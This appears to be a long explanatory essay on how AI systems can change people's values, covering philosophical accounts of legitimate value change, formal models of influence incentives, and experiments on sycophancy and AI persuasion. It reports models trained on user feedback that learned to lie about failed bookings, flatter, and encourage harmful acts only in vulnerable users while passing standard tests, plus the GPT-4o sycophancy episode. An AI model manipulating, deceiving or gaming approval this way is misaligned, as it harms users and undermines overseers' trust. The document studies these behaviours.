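These categories don't cover every case neatly. A company that makes a subscription tedious to cancel, an example of "sludge", is serving itself but may not be hiding anything. Franklin and colleagues discuss "sludge audits", in which an auditor identifies the mechanisms that are changing people's behaviour and preferences and removes those that conflict with their preference-change preferences. This is one of the more practical versions of the test, because an auditor can examine a product's design without first working out each user's deepest values.

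However, meta-preferences aren't a fixed standard. Franklin and colleagues report that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue. An assistant that can make Dana care more about status can probably also make her stop minding that she cares about it more.

### Self-determination

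Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that human values are malleable. The essay is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence whose main claim is that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. She judges whether a change is legitimate by the process that produced it, as political philosophers often judge an institution's legitimacy by how it makes decisions. On this view, whether Dana's new concern for status is legitimate is a separate question from whether status is worth caring about.

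Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion on jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann judges Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, based on how far each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is in between, because they didn't set out to like jazz and the financial interests of the company behind the recommender system shaped what they saw, but nobody coerced them.

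This account is useful to designers of AI systems because they can give people ways to stop or redirect an influence without first deciding which values are good. It also explains what is wrong with Charlie's chatbot, which hinders a legitimate change. But it excludes some changes that people would welcome. One reader compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. A person might endorse the crossing both before and after, although she can't turn back in the middle. Ammann accepts this limitation. Her criterion would forbid people to press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, unless some sophisticated process secured legitimacy for everyone involved. She argues that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

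### Values as the result of ideal reflection

People judge changes in their own values with limited time and information. Some philosophers therefore appeal to what a person would conclude under better conditions. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice. The refrigerator contains only lemonade, so you bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. The same reasoning applies to what someone would want if they had more time to consider arguments or understood their own motives better. Someone who campaigns to ban green shoes, believing he is acting out of kindness, might stop if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness.

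Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied the idea to advanced AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires on which people converge. The condition that people be more like who they wish they were builds meta-preferences into the proposal. The predictions might not converge, because the order in which people hear arguments may affect what they end up wanting.

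Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of them. Christiano's version works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect detailed data about a particular person's brain, and a mathematical search picks out a model that explains the data. The model stands in for the person.
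2. The definition places this model in a hypothetical setting with unlimited computing power, where the person can think, do research and create colleagues.
3. The process eventually produces a number, which represents how good an outcome is.
4. The real AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

The AI has to reason about what the process would produce, much as you reason about your friend and the lemonade, but it doesn't have to run the process. Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He wrote that he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

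Both proposals need a starting version of the person. LessWrong argues that a pill that makes you want to kill people would change what you want but not what is right for you, which depends on your mind as it is now. This is a good reason not to trust an influenced later self. But it assumes that your present mind is sound, and someone who took a milder pill last year would start from the altered mind. Ideal reflection might undo the effect if they learned about the pill and regretted taking it, or it might extend the effect by giving them better arguments for whatever the pill made them want.

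### What to keep out, and who decides

Reflection can go wrong even in a protected setting, so the setting has to exclude some influences. Writing on LessWrong distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change our minds, and mentions the possibility of rotating patterns of pixels that could "hack" a human brain. An idealised Dana should hear good arguments about careers but shouldn't look at such patterns. Flattery and carefully timed appeals to envy are harder to classify.

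The participants in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of Christiano's proposal, raised several other threats:

- **The AI itself.** Its goal depends on what the simulated person concludes, so it has a reason to influence the person towards a goal that is easy to achieve. One participant suggested that the process should take no input from the AI. Christiano thought that the simulated people might eventually let it in, once they were powerful enough to control it.
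- **Isolation.** Someone who spent years in a box thinking about a moral question might become mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could create pleasant surroundings and a community.
- **Distraction.** With unlimited computing power, the person could also create endless entertainment and never finish the work.
- **Drift.** The person's values might change as a side effect of living there. For instance, people who discovered that they existed only in a hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

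Our ability to list these failures is a problem for anyone who wants to define good values as whatever protected deliberation produces. We recognise spite and distraction as failures because we already have some standard for good deliberation. That standard comes from outside the process, and it's the standard we were looking for. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a similar problem for AI systems that learn values. A system seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another.

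Somebody also has to choose the conditions for reflection. Philosophers often assume calm, full information and no pressure, but Franklin and colleagues point out that this choice is itself a meta-preference. Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Dana might reach one answer after a quiet month alone and another after Christmas with her parents. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the developers would have to write the first version of the procedure, so their view of good reflection would affect the outcome of everyone else's.

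Some people may not want to reflect. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* asks what to do about people who want to freeze their moral views because they are pursuing status. Designers could respect that wish and leave the views as they are, whatever produced them, or override it and impose a kind of reflection that those people reject.

If an ordinary assistant tells Dana what she would want on reflection, she can't check the claim, because no one can observe the ideal Dana. The assistant could therefore use the claim to steer her. Such a prediction might help a developer design a system, but it's poor evidence that a particular change in her values was legitimate.

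### When the manipulator produces the endorsement

Suppose Dana reads the full record of how the assistant made her care more about status, and approves. That same year with the assistant may also have changed what she objects to. She may now think that ambitious people need pushing and that a good mentor flatters them. We could ask whether she approves of how she came to hold that view of mentors, but her answer would come from the same influenced mind. A system that can produce her first approval may be able to produce the second as well, so asking more questions of this kind doesn't solve the problem.

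Christman's condition about self-reflection could stop this regress, because whether something inhibited Dana's reflection is a fact about what happened to her and doesn't depend on another judgment by her. But applying the condition requires deciding which influences inhibit reflection, which is close to asking what makes an influence manipulative. The endorsement test needs an account of manipulation to rule out approval that a manipulator produced, so it can't replace one.

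The regress shows that approval isn't sufficient for legitimacy, but approval can still be useful evidence. Changing what someone wants is probably easier than also changing her attitude to every method that might have caused the change. An assistant that learned to flatter Dana because she rated flattery highly may not have changed her opinion of flatterers. If the transcripts appall her, that is a strong sign that something went wrong, but it isn't proof, because other people can manipulate her reaction too. A friend who wants her to stay could go through an innocent transcript with her and make every compliment sound sinister.

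### Possible replies

**Several independent advisers.** Dana could show the record to a friend, a careers adviser and an assistant from another company. A manipulator would have to mislead all of them. If each adviser had a 20% chance of missing the manipulation and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.8%. If they all missed the same cases, it would still be 20%. Assistants from different companies may share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data or rewarded similar behavior. The human advisers may have interests of their own, or may mistake a change they dislike for an illegitimate one. Dana also decides whom to ask, and the assistant may have influenced whom she trusts.

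Making a change reversible limits the damage if it turns out to be a mistake. Dana could keep her old flat for six months, for example, or ask her employer for unpaid leave. Kanwal and Tran similarly recommend that a system uncertain about a person's preferences should preserve their future options, including their ability to revise their beliefs and values. But an option to go back is useful only to someone who might want to use it. If Dana's values have changed enough, she will let the lease expire without regret. Reversibility also can't be a general requirement, because nobody can undo becoming a parent, and we don't usually think that makes a parent's new values illegitimate.

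**Time away from the influence.** If Dana stopped using the assistant for two months and her interest in status faded, that would suggest that the conversations were sustaining it. Some experimental evidence suggests that time away can matter. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which removing people's access to Facebook reduced their political polarisation and increased their reported well-being. It also reduced their news consumption, so they may have become less polarised partly because they knew less.

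How long a value lasts doesn't show where it came from. Beth's new values might last for decades, while Daniel's love of jazz might fade if he stopped listening. Time away is also less useful after a major decision. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis that found a robust sunk-cost effect, meaning people tend to persist with something because they have already invested in it. By the time Dana takes a break, she may have sold her furniture and told all her friends she is leaving.

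**Checks agreed in advance.** Before the year began, Dana could write down what mattered to her, who should review the transcripts, and what sort of change should worry them. The assistant would not yet have influenced her when she set these checks. They would still give authority to her earlier self, with the problems that involves, and years of using other assistants and feeds may already have influenced her. The assistant could also persuade her to relax the checks during the year, so she might need a waiting period or another person's agreement before changing them.

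Kanwal and Tran put advance limits into mathematical form. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy $\pi$ with those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$ and $d$ measures the distance between the two expected states. The system has to satisfy two limits:

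$$\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \le B$$

Suppose we could measure Dana's concern for status from 0 to 100, and that in every week of the year it would be 45 with the assistant and 40 without it. The weekly gap is 5, which is within a $\delta_{\max}$ of 10. Over 52 weeks the gaps add up to 260, so $B$ would have to be at least that large. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline at any one time. A jump of 9 points in a single week would pass. A small change that Dana was glad of would use up more of the budget every week it lasted.

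The limits also depend on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Measured against no intervention, an assistant that helped Dana out of a gambling habit would use up its budget, while one that left her to gamble would use none.

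## How optimising for approval or engagement can produce manipulation

Dana's assistant could lead her to care more about status even if nobody at the company that built it wants that. The company may only have trained the assistant to earn good ratings. If flattery raises ratings, training will make flattery more common. If people who care about status rate flattery highest, training may also favour responses that make people care more about status.

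Training a system to maximise approval or engagement can create an influence incentive, meaning that the system can score higher by changing the person. This can happen whenever the score depends on a person's reactions and the system's outputs can affect what that person believes or wants.

Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender trained for engagement. It could learn to steer people into a long video series, because those who have watched several episodes tend to keep going so as not to waste the time already spent. It could also gain by making users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged. The system has little incentive to try to change people if its outputs barely affect them. Even without such an incentive, a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating its training text.

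### A reward that depends on the person

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this model to people whose preferences change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process has five parts:

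$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states that the world outside the person can be in, and $s_t$ is its state at step $t$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of preferences the person could have, and $\theta_t$ is the preferences they have at step $t$. As before, $\theta$ also covers beliefs and emotions.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system, and $a_t$ is the one it takes at step $t$.
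- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next state and the next preferences, given the present state, the present preferences and the action.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person with preferences $\theta$ gives to the system's taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and thereby reaching state $s_{t+1}$. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ has its own reward function.

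Because the person can change along the way, someone has to decide which preferences score which step, and the model leaves that open. A recommender trained on clicks settles the matter by default, because each click comes from the person as they are that day. Over $H$ steps, it maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

They define influence against a policy of inaction, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of preferences $(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ that the person goes through, and let $\mathbb{P}$ stand for the probabilities of the different sequences. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy $\pi^*$ that is best by that objective satisfies

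$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A system meets this definition when it can't do as well as possible without changing how the person's preferences develop. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor that leads a student to love maths could satisfy it. It also requires a baseline, which is difficult to choose because someone has to say what inaction would mean for a system that people already use every day.

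### Five days of news

Suppose a feed shows one story a day for five days, and each story is either calm or alarming. At first, a reader values a calm story at 6 and an alarming one at 4. Seeing a single alarming story permanently changes these values to 2 for calm stories and 10 for alarming ones. In the notation above, $S$ has only one state, $A$ contains the two kinds of story, and $\Theta$ contains the two sets of preferences.

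The developers train the feed to maximise the sum of the reader's daily scores. Showing only calm stories earns 6 a day for five days, a total of 30. Showing only alarming ones earns 4 on the first day, when the reader still prefers calm, and 10 on each of the next four days, a total of 44. Waiting a day, with one calm story followed by four alarming ones, earns only 6 + 4 + 30 = 40. The best plan is therefore to alarm the reader from the first day, even though the developers may have intended only that people should like what they see.

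The two plans compare differently if we use other preferences to score them:

| Preferences used for scoring | Always calm | Always alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Those the reader has on each day | 30 | 44 |
| Those the reader started with | 30 | 20 |
| Those each plan ends with | 30 | 50 |

The reader would choose the calm week before their preferences change but the alarming one afterwards, when they would look back on a calm week and score it at only 10. No plan is best by both sets of preferences, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

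The total of 44 also combines scores from two different states of mind. Adding them assumes that the changed reader's 10 and the original reader's 6 are on the same scale. But alarming news may only make people react more strongly to everything. In that case the extra 14 points wouldn't show that the reader was better off, though the feed would still learn to pursue them.

The result also depends on how far ahead the feed optimises. Compared with calm news, changing the reader with alarming news loses 2 points on the first day and gains 4 on every later day. Calm news wins by 6 to 4 over one day, but alarming news wins by 14 to 12 over two. If the first alarming story upset the reader enough to score it at −10, the two plans would tie at 30 over five days, and alarming news would win over six. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who can change once and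 can't change back. If the average reward obtainable after the change is higher than the best average obtainable without it, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough period creates an influence incentive.

A short horizon doesn't remove every such incentive, though. Clickbait raises engagement today but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that optimises only for the next click doesn't account for that lost trust, so it may keep serving clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would drop.

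### The same numbers with music

The same example works with familiar songs in place of the calm stories and demanding music in place of the alarming ones. The listener at first values familiar songs at 6 and demanding pieces at 4, but after hearing one demanding piece, values familiar songs at 2 and demanding pieces at 10. The totals are the same as before, so a feed that maximises daily scores will again change the person. But in this case, many people would say the change was good for the listener.

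The same thing happened when piano practice replaced Bob's conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that when two such cases are mathematically identical, no general rule based only on states, actions, transitions and rewards can classify the change as acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other.

One could object that the model leaves out too much, such as whether the alarming stories were true and whether the reader knew what the feed was doing. Carroll and colleagues reply that in practice it would be very hard to include everything that matters and to get people to express it as reward. The objection seems right in principle, but accepting it means accepting that the scores don't capture what separates the two cases.

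The model defined by Carroll and colleagues leaves out, among other things, people's preferences about how their own preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues consider essential to the ethics of the subject. People in the model score events and can't directly score a change in themselves. If they could, and the news reader gave −20 to becoming someone who prefers alarming stories, the alarming plan would fall to 24 and the calm plan would win. A listener who hoped to develop more adventurous taste might give +5 to the matching change. The two cases would then have different numbers, but the developers would have to learn those numbers from something other than clicks. They would also have to get the size of the penalty right, since anything smaller than 14 would leave the alarming plan ahead.

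Reward alone doesn't show whether a system is manipulating people, because a system can also earn high reward by serving them well. A large change in someone's preferences isn't proof of manipulation either, since the person may have learned something.

### Training language models on user feedback

An incentive to manipulate users does harm only if training finds a way to exploit it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would, using language models that were small even by the standards of the time. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a thumbs-up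 or thumbs-down for each conversation, and then repeated the process with the updated model.

The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

- **Therapy-style talk.** A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gives high ratings for support. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Help with bookings.** The booking tool fails, and the user can't see that it has failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried.
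- **Advice about a risky first step.** A user is unsure whether to try something like smoking. The simulated users enjoyed it if they went ahead, and that raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed them too. The advice setting most resembles the news feed, because the model scored higher by changing what the person did. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback in this setting was unrealistic.

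For the therapy setting, they also dropped the assumption that every user rewards bad advice. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. If 98 of 100 users mark down harmful encouragement and 2 mark it up, a model has to treat the two groups differently to get high ratings from everyone. A high average rating therefore doesn't show that the system treats every user well.

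Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) often showed little change. In the 2% condition, the model scored no differently than before training. Mixing in safety data reduced the harm only slightly in the therapy setting, though it improved the test scores. Filtering out bad conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage the user.

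Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. Written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, so these justifications may not show intent, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from them.

The experiment shows that approval training can make a well-behaved model manipulative without anyone asking for it. It can't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. It also didn't demonstrate a preference shift. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to increase the harm. Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming", meaning the model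 exploited flaws in how users already gave ratings, and distinguish it from a deeper and more lasting change in users' values.

Some evidence from real people supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things came from some of the few platforms publicly known to use such feedback. This pattern is only suggestive, since those platforms probably differed from others in many ways.

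### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

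The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the new version.

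The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on measures of approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This resembles the clickbait problem, since a compliment may please someone on the first day but annoy them after a month.

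OpenAI's account is good evidence that the company added a user-approval signal to its training, found that users approved of the result, and soon afterwards judged it harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI also reports that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but gives no evidence that this happens generally. The obvious test would be to rerun the training without the new signal, which nobody outside the company could do. The account also doesn't show that anyone's values changed during the few days the update was in use.

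### How much of sycophancy comes from approval

Many researchers have assumed that models become sycophantic because people reward agreement. Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, in supervised fine-tuning it imitates example answers, and in preference training it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. If people rewarding agreement were the main cause, sycophancy should rise mostly during preference training.

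*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after every training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in a further stage that rewards answers a program can check. The datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were ones used for supervised fine-tuning.

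The 92% somewhat understates the role of preferences. The opinion test offers two options, so a model choosing at random would agree with the user about half the time. Tülu 3's agreement rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, which increased its agreement beyond chance by about a fifth. The developers of these models used prepared sets of compared answers, whereas Williams and colleagues simulated repeated retraining on ratings from a model's own users. The results therefore don't contradict that experiment, but they make it unlikely that approval is the only source of sycophancy.

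The personality a developer chooses for a model can also contribute to manipulation. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points on prompts in which the user stated a belief.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have grouped two behaviours under one name. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In another, the user objected only after the model had answered.

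They also distinguished between how far a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model already held its answer. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 3 units on their scale. A claim that reduces that lead by 2 units leaves the answer unchanged, but would probably overturn a lead of 1. Training that makes models more confident can therefore reduce how often they change their answers, even if users' claims move them as far as before.

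Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The pretrained models mostly did not give way to an objection that gave no reasons, but every version with further training did, including those that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues did find pretrained models abandoning correct answers under pressure, but their simulated users also offered justifications and citations, which may account for the difference.

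If Dana mentions in her question that she expects to accept the job and the assistant defers to her, it may therefore have learned that deference in pretraining. If it first advises her to stay and drops the advice as soon as she objects, it more likely learned to do so in later training. Both inferences are extrapolated from questions with known answers, and whether she should move has no known answer.

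## How far conversations with AI change people's views

An AI system that has learned to flatter people, or been told to argue for one side, may not change anyone's mind. Researchers use randomised experiments to measure how much it changes people's views. Most of these experiments are about politics, because it is easy to write down a political position, have a language model argue for it and ask people how much they agree.

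### Isolating the effect of one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Participants rated the proposal again immediately afterwards, and the researchers invited them back months later for a third rating.

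Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 after the persuasive conversation and from 50 to 52 after the control conversation. Something other than the argument, perhaps just being asked twice, probably accounts for 2 of the 12 points, so the effect is 10. In simplified form, the researchers estimate

$$y_{\text{after}} = \alpha + \beta\, y_{\text{before}} + \tau\, T + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_{\text{before}}$ and $y_{\text{after}}$ are a person's two ratings, and $T$ is 1 for a persuasive conversation and 0 for a control. The main quantity of interest is $\tau$, the effect of the conversation. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ reflects how well the first rating predicts the second, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. Because people were randomly assigned to conversations, $\tau$ can be read as an effect. Including the first rating mainly makes the estimate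 more precise, since most of the disagreement between two people after a ten-minute chat existed beforehand. The full model also allows for differences between issues and between persuaders, and for people who took part more than once.

Dropouts can bias the comparison, for example if people who found the AI irritating leave before giving a second rating. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants in these experiments left before that rating, and in two of the four studies the dropout rate differed between groups. The AI's advantage over human persuaders remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout.

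$\tau$ measures efficacy. It doesn't show whether the conversation was manipulative, because correcting a false belief about a tax can change someone's view more than a guilt trip does. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and the only variation that clearly weakened the effect was forbidding the system to use evidence and reasoned counterargument. On most of the philosophical accounts, that makes a large effect look more like rational persuasion than manipulation, provided the evidence was true.

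### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest of these studies, and the source of Simon's figure of around 10 points, is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

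Larger models were more persuasive: each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Differences in later training mattered more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though the researchers assumed they were the same size.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for the open models. A small open model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The large commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable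 effect on how persuasive the models were.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, the technique people worry about most, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. Of the eight instructions, the one to give lots of facts and evidence worked best. It shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing is a conversational method that human campaigners use.

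Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by roughly 0.3 points per claim. The claims were mostly accurate, with 81% rated more accurate than not. However, several of the changes that raised persuasion lowered accuracy:

- Telling the newer GPT-4o to use information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.
- Choosing replies with the reward model cut the open models' share by 2.2 percentage points.
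- The newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods are probably a by-product of saying so much, since a model that has used up its best-supported facts can only add weaker ones.

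The reward model is also an example of what Klenk calls carelessness. It selected replies for their predicted effect, whether or not they showed the listener a good reason. This made the arguments less accurate, although nobody had asked for that. By Klenk's standard, those conversations were manipulative even when every fact in them was correct. The persuasion score doesn't measure this difference, because a scrupulous arguer who changed people's views by the same amount would get the same score.

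### Voters in three countries

People have often hardly thought about policy questions, but their choice of candidate is more settled. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change that choice in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. They again randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other. The Swiss computer magazine PCtipp reports in *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election, as did 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025.

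A conversation of about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He added that people may not vote the way they say they will.

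The Americans may have moved less because they had already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. So familiarity with the choice probably mattered more than any national resistance to argument.

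As in the British study, chatbots that couldn't use facts were much less persuasive, and the most common tactics were being polite and citing evidence. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand thinks this is likely because the models reproduce patterns in their training data.

News reports often add that the American effect was about four times that of a typical political advertisement. The comparison is fair as a measure of the effect per encounter, but the encounters differ greatly in length. The same problem arises in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one of its studies, a chatbot had up to 500 seconds with each participant, while the human persuaders appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds. If a chatbot is more persuasive under those conditions, the extra time may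 be part of the reason.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave human persuaders a better chance against AI. They ran four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, in which people exchanged text messages with a human or an AI without being told which. The humans included random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

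AI shifted people's views by about 13 points relative to the control conversation, compared with 4.7 points for random members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for tournament winners and 8.3 for elite debaters. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, versus 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

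The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours of this, the debaters reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Limiting the AI to human length and speed closed the gap, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without these limits, it sent 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With them, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants rated it lower mainly for weaker arguments and for teaching them less.

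This is stronger evidence that information matters than the earlier correlation, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. But the limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. In *Just the Facts*, however, an instruction to be concise halved the length of the conversations and cut the claims by about a third, to 17.7, with no clear loss of effect. At 0.3 points per claim, losing about nine claims would reduce the effect by less than 3 points, which that experiment might well have failed to detect.

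Participants were poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This weakens the case for calling the effect rational persuasion, which requires reasons that people can inspect and reject. Participants were free to reject the claims, but they had little chance to inspect 37 claims in a fast conversation.

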